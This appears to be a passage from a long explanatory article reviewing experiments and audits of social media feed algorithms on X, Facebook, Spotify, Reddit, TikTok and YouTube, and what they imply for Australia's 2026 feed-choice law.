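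All of this relies on a language model to decide which values a post expresses, and people themselves disagree about that. In an earlier paper on the method, *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The table gives the average correlation between one person's ratings of a post and those from another source:

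| Compared with... | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.29 |
| The same model, adjusted to the individual rater | 0.33 |

The adjusted model, the kind used in the study of X, predicts what someone will see in a post better than another person's opinion does. That is an easy standard to meet, although the researchers chose a strict measure of agreement.

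Random errors in the labels would mostly pull the correlations towards zero, so they are unlikely to have made a good match look like a bad one. A consistent error could have done so. For example, if the model labelled every angry post about crime as expressing "societal security", the algorithm would seem to promote security when it was promoting anger. The earlier paper also found that for 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. Because the labels are adjusted to each person, this tendency may make the accounts people follow seem to match their values better than they do.

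Sharing a post's values is also different from wanting to see it. A person who ranks tradition last may still want to see posts about Christmas markets. Milli's participants said whether they wanted to see a tweet, but the survey of values has no equivalent question.

### Likes, reposts and replies

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did on X during the next 24 hours. The table shows how well the values in the posts they reacted to matched their own:

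| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

This is why the paper says the misalignment reflects a tension in users' own behaviour. People follow, like and repost what fits their values, but they also stop to argue with what doesn't. A woman who cares about tolerance might like ten posts that welcome refugees, then reply to one that demands their deportation. The ranking model records eleven interactions but not her disapproval. Twitter's 2023 weights counted a reply as much as 27 likes, so her one reply would outweigh all ten likes. The model then learns to show her more posts like the one she argued with, and her replies to some of those reinforce the pattern.

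Press coverage presented this as a finding about anger. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns what users hate and shows them more of it. But the study measured the values that posts express, not whether posts angered anyone or were meant to. The headline would have better suited the 2023 study, which did measure anger. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from the university institute that partly funded the work, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures show the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up over 93% of reactions, and only replies didn't follow that pattern.

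The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 reactions by 149 people, and about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. Nobody varied the weight on replies to see whether the feed changed. The researchers therefore describe the cycle as consistent with their data and say that future work must test it causally.

A simpler explanation for the difference between the parties is that the algorithm promotes conservative posts to everyone. The promoted values include tradition and security, and if Democrats care less about these than Republicans do, a gap would appear even if nobody replied to posts. The 2023 data also suggest this kind of effect. For left-leaning users, the algorithm raised the share of political tweets that leaned right from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the share that leaned left was 21% in both feeds. Another study of X, summarised by Nature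 Asia (2026), also found that the algorithm showed more conservative posts. Epstein told 404 Media that there might simply be more right-wing material on the platform, or that the two parties' supporters might react differently, and declined to speculate further.

Even if the cycle is real, users still choose to reply. Some people enjoy arguing, and others feel a duty to answer falsehoods. The woman who replies to the post about deportation is acting on her belief in tolerance, and she may want to keep seeing such posts so she can challenge them. Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, told Stanford HAI that feeds shouldn't favour confrontation but also shouldn't show people only what they agree with.

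The operator helps determine which side of the users' tension wins, because it sets how much each kind of engagement counts. If a reply counted for no more than a like, the ten posts about welcoming refugees would outweigh the one about deportation.

### Reasoning back to the formula and the operator

X's ranking formula evidently gives little weight to users' values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set sliders for 19 values and re-ranked their X feeds to match. They report that, in experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted. Participants recognised feeds based on a single value 72.6% of the time and feeds combining several values 61.5% of the time. The order of posts had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the engagement ranking. But ranking posts by almost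 any unrelated quality, such as the number of vowels, would also give a correlation near zero. The result therefore suggests that the formula does not take these values into account, but not that it works against them.

Neither of the two main studies observed the ranking formula, and the rankings could have causes other than predicted engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 151 times in Milli's chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the algorithmic ones, where they made up about 8% of all tweets. No other account gained nearly as much. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to artificially boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Either a special rule for his account or a model that predicts it will draw many replies could produce these feeds.

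The operator's aim is even harder to infer, since managers could have chosen the same weights whether they wanted quarrels or mistook replies for interest. The most direct evidence came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the 2026 study by confirming that the algorithm had once favoured replies, though he said it no longer did. According to his post, quoted by 404 Media, the company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same material. He said it then multiplied the value of predicted replies by 15 when a post came from a friend, which cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude".

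If that is right, X's managers saw the quarrelling as a fault by then, and could mostly remove it by changing one term. Bier gave no figures to support the claim and did not say how long the company had known about the problem before acting.

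## What experiments show about the effects of feeds on people

Bier's claim was about the posts X displayed, not about whether such posts change the people who read them. Testing for that effect requires finding out how the same people would have turned out with a different feed.

Comparing the users of two feeds isn't enough, because people choose their feeds. In 2023 X offered an algorithmic tab and a chronological one, and those who used the chronological tab were slightly older, more often had degrees and relied on X more for news. If their politics differed from other users', the feed might not be the reason. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets which feed. With enough participants the two groups start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody has measured, so:

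estimated effect = average outcome with one feed − average outcome with the other

Chance still affects the result of any single trial, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the measured difference, which is simple to calculate.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

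Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran such an experiment without X's help. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological tab for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

Before the trial, 76% of participants had been using X's default algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomised both groups, so they could separately measure the effects of starting to use the algorithmic feed and of stopping.

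About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and among the few hundred who ran a browser extension, the researchers could see that 89% had. The main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it, because dropping those who switched would have spoiled the randomisation. For example, if the people who hated the algorithm's political posts had switched back, those left in the algorithmic group would have been unusually fond of such posts. Comparing by assignment tends to understate the effect on people who kept to their feed, but here the estimate for those people was very similar.

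The table shows how far each switch moved the results, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed where they were:

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
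| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the figures in the first column, but none in the second, are statistically significant. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to a point more conservative than about 55% of it. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That part of the trial had three times as many people, so a shift of 0.12 back towards liberal opinions would probably have shown up.

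The movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported, their life satisfaction, or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). Milli and colleagues had found that people felt worse about the other side just after reading the algorithm's tweets, but such brief reactions need not build into lasting dislike. Party loyalty is also slow to change, so seven weeks may have been too short.

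Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people followed. They collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed after the trial. People who had been moved to the algorithm were 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers then worked out what these people's chronological feeds would have contained. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological tab.

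Suppose the algorithm shows a man a post by a campaigner against immigration, and he follows her. If he later turns the algorithm off, he still sees her posts. Researchers who began an experiment at that point would find no change in his opinions and might conclude that the algorithm had never influenced his views.

The explanation also fits earlier experiments in which people left a platform, and so lost both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

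Nobody in the trial had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two halves of the experiment involved different kinds of people, and those who had chosen a chronological feed may react more strongly to an algorithmic one. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the difference in results, but the researchers acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could explain it. A better test would give the algorithm to people who had never used it, then take it away from a random half of them.

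### A recommendation whose effects faded

Even a recommender's large effects on behaviour may not last. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analyse an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed them a shelf of ten podcasts to try. Half got suggestions based on their taste in music, and the rest got the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

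The personalised shelf increased podcast plays by 29%. It also appeared to narrow what people listened to, although the answer depends on whom one counts. The researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy:

−Σ *s* ln *s*

where *s* is the share of a person's listening that goes to each category. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. People who play nothing also score 0. Across all users, therefore, personalisation raised average variety by 21%, simply because more people had started listening. Among those who played at least one podcast, variety was 11.5% lower.

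The second comparison isn't fully randomised, because the personalised shelf attracted people whom the popular one didn't, and they may already have had narrower tastes. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw, and again found a drop of about 11%. Listeners also became more different from one another.

The researchers then followed the users until mid-July. The differences shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Spotify varied how prominently it displayed podcasts during those months, so this is an imperfect test of whether the effects fade. Two weeks of recommendations may also have less lasting effects than two years of them.

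Following alone can't explain why effects persist, since the personalised shelf also led more Spotify users to follow podcasts. But a followed podcast stays in the user's library, while X keeps showing posts from followed accounts in the feed. The effects may last when the platform keeps delivering content from what the user followed.

### A null result from the 2020 election

The best-known evidence that ranking has no political effect comes from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the algorithm.

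Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and these didn't change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess.

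Because the academics worked with Meta, the company could change people's feeds directly and record what they saw, while Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants to report which tab they had used. But Meta could also alter the algorithm during the academics' experiment.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected on these grounds in a letter to *Science*, which had published the study. Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that changed how it ranked posts, so the people who kept the "usual" algorithm were getting a modified version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary algorithm shows a person ten untrustworthy posts a week, the emergency version six, and a chronological feed nine. Switching to a chronological feed would then increase untrustworthy posts by three a week in an experiment run during the emergency, but reduce them by one in an ordinary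 month.

The emergency didn't bias the comparison between the two groups. People were assigned to them at random and both groups lived through the same weeks, so the experiment still measured what happened when people lost the algorithm that Meta was then running. But the results may not apply to other times. This doubt is most serious for the finding on untrustworthy posts, because the emergency measures directly affected what the algorithm showed.

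The emergency measures may not matter much for the null result on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching the algorithm off, on another platform and in a summer with no general election. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when the algorithm is removed for people who have already been using it. If those people had already followed the pages and groups it suggested, a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from those pages and groups. Nobody has shown that this happened on Facebook, where many of the accounts people follow belong to friends and relatives. But the null result can't rule it out, so it doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm never affected anyone's politics.

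### Changing one ingredient

Switching a whole algorithm on changes many things at once. In the X experiment, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts that participants would have seen in each tab:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
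| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The posts the algorithm showed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. Any of these differences could have changed people's opinions, and the experiment can't show which ones did. Seeing less than half as many news reports might matter as much as seeing somewhat more posts from activists.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-order X's algorithmic feed as it loaded, so they didn't need the company's permission. The extension changed only the position of posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, moving them down for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had shifted by about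 two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with fewer hostile posts and colder with more.

So hostile posts can affect polarisation, even though switching on X's entire algorithm had no detectable effect on it. These results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues may have changed people's exposure to hostility by more than X's algorithm does, and the algorithm's other changes, such as showing more entertainment, may have offset the effect of hostile posts. The trials also ran in different years and for different lengths of time. Piccardi and colleagues showed that an operator could reduce hostility between parties by changing the ranking, but not how much hostility the operator's own ranking adds.

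A post's position in a feed also matters, but its effect is hard to study because posts at the top get more comments partly due to their content. To get around this, Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, used a public copy of Reddit's code to recalculate the score that ordered posts in the site's largest politics community.

If the top post has a score of 50.0 and the second has 49.9, the second post takes the top place when its score reaches 50.1 a few minutes later. Its position has changed even though the post is almost the same. Comparing the comments that posts receive just before and just after such a crossing therefore isolates the effect of position, much as assigning positions at random would. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

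Moving from second place to first increased a post's comments by 43.6%, and moving up a place further down the page had a smaller effect. Strictly, these results apply to posts that are nearly tied. A recommender that learns from comments could therefore count the effects of its own past rankings as users' tastes.

Moehring then combined these estimates with records of who commented on what, and modelled rankings that Reddit had never used. In the model, a personalised feed that maximised comments would widen the differences between users. People who already commented on articles from reliable publishers would keep doing so, while people who favoured less reliable publishers would get even more of their articles. Ranking purely for engagement with reliable publishers would reduce total comments by 5.0%. A compromise would raise the average user's share of comments on reliable publishers by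 6.8 percentage points and reduce total comments by only 2.0%.

These last figures are predictions that assume users keep the same tastes and publishers keep writing the same kinds of articles. Either could change if the formula were actually changed.

### Amplified compared with what

People often say that a feed "amplifies" a party or a kind of post. The word only has a definite meaning relative to a baseline, and Twitter had an unusually good one. When it introduced its algorithm in 2016, it left a random group of users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this control group of nearly two million daily users in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*. For a politician's tweets, amplification can be defined as:

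(share of algorithm users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

Huszár and colleagues measured how much Twitter's algorithm amplified politicians' tweets by comparing users who had the algorithm with a control group who didn't. If a senator's tweets reach 3% of the control group and 6% of the other users, the amplification is 100%; if they reach the same share of both, it is zero. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme parties more than moderate ones.

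A chronological feed is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one, as the many Reuters tweets in Milli and colleagues' study showed. The smaller share of news in X's algorithmic feeds can mean that the algorithm demotes news, or that chronological order strongly favours newsrooms over people who post once a week. Spotify's researchers used popular podcasts as their baseline, and Moehring used Reddit's existing order, so "the effect of personalisation" means something different in each study.

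The choice between ratios and differences matters too. Gauthier and colleagues give the conservative share of the political posts that each group of participants saw:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% | 3.9 points | 72% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% | 1.8 points | 3% |

By either measure, the algorithm amplified conservative posts more for Democrats, but apparently the opinions that changed were those of Republicans and independents. Amplification describes what a feed shows, and someone who sees twice as many posts from the other side may dislike the extra posts too and keep the same opinions.

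Members of Twitter's control group had gone for years without the algorithm's suggestions, so comparing them with other users can capture differences in whom people had come to follow. A trial of a few weeks mostly captures the algorithm's immediate choices. But even Twitter's control group wasn't fully isolated from the algorithm, because its members followed people who used it.

### Users who influence one another, and trials that end

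The simple subtraction assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. On a social network it does, and statisticians call this problem interference. Suppose a platform's algorithm promotes a rumour, and a test finds that 30% of people with the algorithm see it, against 20% of people with a chronological feed. The measured effect is 10 percentage points. But most of the chronological-feed users who saw the rumour did so only because friends with the algorithm had reposted it. If nobody had the algorithm, 5% might see it, so the algorithm's full effect would be 25 points.

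Interference can also make a test exaggerate a new feed's effect. If the new feed shows people a shop's posts and they buy the last of its stock, people with the old feed will buy less than they would have without the test. One remedy is to randomise whole towns or groups of friends, so that most of a person's contacts have the same feed. This makes the result less precise, because 50 towns supply far fewer independent comparisons than 50,000 people.

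Participants in the independent experiment on X were scattered among millions of users and could have had little influence on one another, so the experiment gives a fair estimate of what happens when one person switches feeds and everyone else keeps theirs. Switching the whole country would have a different effect, because the people who write the posts would adapt.

A trial's length also limits what it can show. Piccardi and colleagues observed people for ten days, and the X experiment lasted seven weeks. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations might double over the following year, or level off once people have followed all the new accounts that interest them. The Spotify results show that one can't just multiply a two-week effect by 26 to estimate the effect over a year. A short trial that finds no effect can't rule out slow changes either. Facebook's own test of its quality ratings took far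 longer than a few weeks to show that people had become less active.

### What this implies for Australia

Australia will soon try something like these experiments nationwide, without a control group. On 25 November 2026, its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires technology companies to reduce foreseeable harms and sets fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The law includes a plan called "My Feed, My Way".

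Under the Australian government's plan, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed, either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). Some coverage went further and described the plan as a move to chronological defaults, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026). GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option specifies whose posts appear but not their order. The details depend on rules that the minister has yet to make, and the government has announced a 12-month transition.

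The experiments suggest that opting out of an algorithmic feed will do little to change people's politics, at least for the first few months. They will still follow the same accounts. They may well spend less time on the apps, as people did in the Meta study, and Hutchinson reports that platforms have long said the same about chronological feeds. Spending less time there could be the main benefit for someone who wishes they could stop scrolling.

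A new user who chooses the following feed on their first day never receives the algorithm's suggestions of whom to follow. The X experiment found its effects among people who started getting those suggestions, but they were mostly middle-aged Americans with established accounts. Australia bans under-16s from social media, so many new users there will be 16-year-olds who follow nobody yet, and no experiment described here tested anyone like them.

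The order of posts could matter as much as their source. If a platform sorts the following feed by time, people might see fewer insults but more political posts and more untrustworthy ones, judging by the Meta results. If it sorts the feed by predicted replies, much of the old ranking remains. Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured posts that fitted people's values poorly even when it chose only among posts from accounts they followed.

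Critics mostly worry that few people will opt out. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people get algorithmic recommendations only if they ask for them. Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Wilkes's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* (2026), calls an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea" and predicts that most people will never find the switch. The required notification partly addresses this problem, since users won't have to look for the switch, but a notice can be easy to dismiss. The European Union has required platforms to let users switch off profiling since 2024, and regulators complained that the companies didn't make it simple enough, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Australia targets social media algorithms with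 new user-choice rules* (2026). On X in 2023, when both tabs were freely available, three-quarters of the American participants were using the default tab.

Moehring instead concludes from the Reddit model that changing what a personalised feed optimises may do more good than letting people opt out of it. Opting out does not help the people who stay. In the model, a ranking that took account of publishers' reliability improved the quality of what people engaged with. An unpersonalised ranking that maximised comments reduced engagement by about as much, but hardly improved that quality.

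Australia could also learn more than any of these studies has shown. If platforms sent the notification to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else, researchers could compare the two groups to see how being offered a choice affects people.

### Why an effect doesn't reveal an intention

The experiment measured the effect of X's algorithm, which moved people's opinions to the right. It can't show whether Elon Musk, who owned X at the time and endorsed Trump about a year later, wanted that effect, because several different aims could have produced it.

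X might have ended up with the same feed if its operator had cared only about engagement. Its algorithm selected posts with far more likes, reposts and comments than those in the chronological tab. If conservative activists were better at drawing reactions, a formula with no political term would promote them under any owner. Two results make this explanation more plausible. Twitter's algorithm already favoured the right when Huszár and colleagues studied it, before Musk bought the company. When Moehring modelled a Reddit feed that maximised only comments, right-leaning publishers gained the most.

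Neither result rules out that Musk wanted the tilt. An owner who liked it could have left it alone or strengthened it, and participants would have had the same experience in every case. Gauthier and colleagues warn that effects like those they found depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Even if the algorithm had influenced nobody, its owner might still have tried to use it to influence people and failed.

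The two explanations make different predictions about individual posts. If engagement accounts for the whole tilt, a conservative post and a liberal one with the same predicted reactions from the same user should get the same score. Testing that requires evidence about how the recommender treats particular posts or about the formula itself, which even a large survey of users' opinions can't provide.

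## Inferring an objective from test accounts and donated data

X's engineers can look up how their recommender scored a particular post. Outsiders have to work it out from what goes into the system and what comes out. They mainly do this in three ways:

| Method | What goes in | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Details and actions that the researchers choose | Everything the platform recommends to the account |
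| Data donation | A real person's past behaviour | The parts of their platform data that the person hands over |
| Browser extensions | A real person's current behaviour | The posts on the screen, including ones the person ignores |

### What each method gets wrong

A test account, or "sock puppet", is usually run by a program that opens the platform, follows set rules and logs the recommendations. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used such programs to record the homepage, search results, sidebar and autoplay videos. It used each account only once, so that one test's viewing history couldn't affect the next. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that test accounts also show how a platform treats a user before past activity influences its recommendations.

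Two accounts that behave identically can get very different feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran such pairs for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that the hashtags on the two accounts' videos overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with about 20% for videos within a single account's feed. If researchers ran one left-wing account and one right-wing account, much of the difference between their feeds could therefore be due to chance.

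Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat audits from several years earlier, which had found that following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most. They found instead that watching a video had the most influence. TikTok may have changed, or it may never have registered the test accounts' actions. In the account data the researchers requested from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, so the website was probably the cause.

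In data donation, users download a copy of their data, which European law entitles them to, and give some of it to researchers. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, explain that these files can include searches, viewing records and private messages, and that researchers can link them to surveys of the same people. The files record real behaviour and may go back years, but many people drop out before donating. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those managed it. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 people to donate their TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of them never came back. If compulsive users are more embarrassed about their histories and so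 donate less often, the donated data will make compulsive use look rarer than it is.

The files also have gaps. TikTok's viewing history covered only the last 180 days, and some of the videos had disappeared before the researchers could look them up. According to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), neither donated data nor TikTok's data service for researchers includes the platform's moderation decisions or the characteristics its software detects in a video. An investigator who finds that a video reached few people therefore can't tell whether TikTok demoted it or viewers skipped it.

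A browser extension records posts as the page loads, so it can capture what the recommender offered as well as what the person chose. Researchers can also use it to ask people about the posts, as in Milli's study of Twitter, or to change the order of the posts, as in Piccardi's. But it misses what people do in phone apps, and people who let researchers watch their screens may be unusual or behave differently while watched. Extensions also break when a site changes its page structure, which TikTok did several times during Mosnar and colleagues' study.

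### TikTok's treatment of polarising topics

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok steers people towards polarising topics. The audit used 68 test accounts set up to show interest in the flat-Earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Most were also set up to favour one side of their topic. Cooking served as a neutral comparison.

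Each account first searched for videos that suited its topic and side, then watched 25 of them in full, liking and bookmarking each one. After waiting a day, it spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, usually for 15 days. The language model GPT-4.1 classified every video using its description and audio transcript. If a video suited the account's topic and side, the account watched, liked and bookmarked it. Most accounts did the same with cooking videos. They skipped everything else after a second or two.

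Half of the 64 one-sided accounts began with 25 cooking videos as well as 25 on their polarising topic. Their feeds soon consisted mostly of cooking, and watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after the third day hardly changed this. The other half began with only the polarising topic, but still liked any cooking videos they came across. The table shows how many videos on each topic TikTok then recommended to those accounts:

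| Topic | Videos on the topic (eight accounts, 15 days) |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Politics quickly rose to 60–80% of the feed and mostly stayed there, whereas cooking gradually displaced the other three topics. Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats topics prone to misinformation differently. They argue that popularity can't fully explain this, because people have used the leading vaccine and political hashtags about equally often.

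The accounts' own behaviour could explain part of the result, though. An account that saw few vaccine videos and many cooking videos liked mostly cooking videos, which may have led TikTok to recommend more of them. A small initial difference in the supply of videos could thus have grown into a large difference in recommendations. Total hashtag use is also a poor measure of how many new videos people posted on a topic during that fortnight.

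Accounts that took one side in politics mostly saw videos from that side, and TikTok treated the two sides about equally. The remaining four accounts watched and liked videos from both sides. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the political videos they saw went from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days in January 2026. Some earlier audits had found a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that political events that month could explain the leftward tilt, and that TikTok may treat new automated accounts differently from established users.

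### Separating the recommender from the user

One way to isolate the platform's effect is to keep the rule for how an account behaves the same and change one thing the platform can see. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this by running 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election in November 2024. The accounts represented 14 invented people, and the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to determine how each person would react to a post. Of each person's 80 accounts, 20 kept the original profile, 20 had a different age, 20 had a name suggesting a different gender, and 20 connected from a different place.

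On average, these changes made almost no difference to how toxic or political the feeds were. For particular invented people, significant effects turned up about twice as often as chance alone would predict, but in different directions. X therefore probably responds to such details for some users. But chance could account for about half of these effects, so any single one could easily be false.

Morosini and colleagues also found more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one, which broadly agrees with the studies of real users. Their test accounts followed a language model's predictions of how someone such as a conservative pensioner would behave, and the model's instructions encouraged it to react to at least one post in five.

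Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, instead based their bots on real people's viewing histories. They took 125 histories of 120 YouTube videos each from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans, recorded by the ratings company Nielsen. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right material and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist channels.

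For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the 60 videos that the person had actually gone on to watch. The other three ignored the person's choices. One always took the first video in the sidebar, another took a random sidebar video, and the last took a random video from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

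user's preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people did. They would have watched more partisan ones if YouTube had been pulling people towards extremes. The estimated gap was 0.029 for the first sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos, and it didn't change as the accounts watched more recommendations.

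A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's tastes change. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar about 30 videos later, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is the strongest evidence that demand, more than the recommender, drives what people watch. It covers YouTube after 2019, when the company began demoting borderline videos, so the recommender may be moderate because of that change. The researchers also compressed months of desktop viewing into two or three days, and YouTube's recommendations may differ when people watch at a normal pace.

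The comparison also can't show what people would have watched without a recommender, because they made their choices on ordinary YouTube, with its recommender running. Suppose the sidebar offers a man 30 videos, three of them far-right, and he always picks one of the three. An account choosing at random would pick a far-right video only a tenth of the time, so the method would attribute the difference to his preferences. That is reasonable, but he might have watched something else if YouTube hadn't offered him those three.

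*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent audits of YouTube find only very mild ideological narrowing and no "rabbit holes" leading to extremism. Researchers still disagree about whether YouTube's recommendations lean to one political side.

### What people want, are shown and click on

Even an operator's own records may not show how much its recommender influences users. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses a mobile news app's internal logs from the first half of 2026 to compare the interests users had selected (preference), the articles on their recommendation lists (exposure) and the articles they opened (consumption). The data covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

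For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests, but the figure was still 62% when Park randomly swapped the stated interests between users. Only 11.3% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles from that day's recommendation list, compared with 9.1% expected by chance from the day's pool of recommended articles. About two-thirds of all clicks came from headline sections of the app. Researchers who had only a donated click history might have attributed those clicks to the recommendation lists. The risk is smaller on TikTok, which opens on a single recommended feed.

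Comparing recommendations with clicks can exaggerate how narrow users' choices are, because someone who opens five articles can't cover as many categories as a list of 60. In the logs, the largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. When Park cut each user's recommendations to the number of articles that user had opened, most of the gap in one measure of variety disappeared, though clicks were still somewhat more concentrated. The logs don't record whether anyone saw a recommended article before clicking on it, so they can't be used to tell whether the list caused the click.

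### Why rankings don't reveal the weights

Even a perfect record of what a platform showed people would leave its formula uncertain. In the example from the first section, the complaint about cyclists (post B) outranks the holiday photo (post A) whenever a reply counts for more than three likes, so an auditor who sees B on top can't tell whether a reply counts for 4 likes or 27. *Uncovering Influence Cookbooks* (2016) points out that, in general, a formula is harder to infer from ranks than from scores, because different scores can produce the same ranking.

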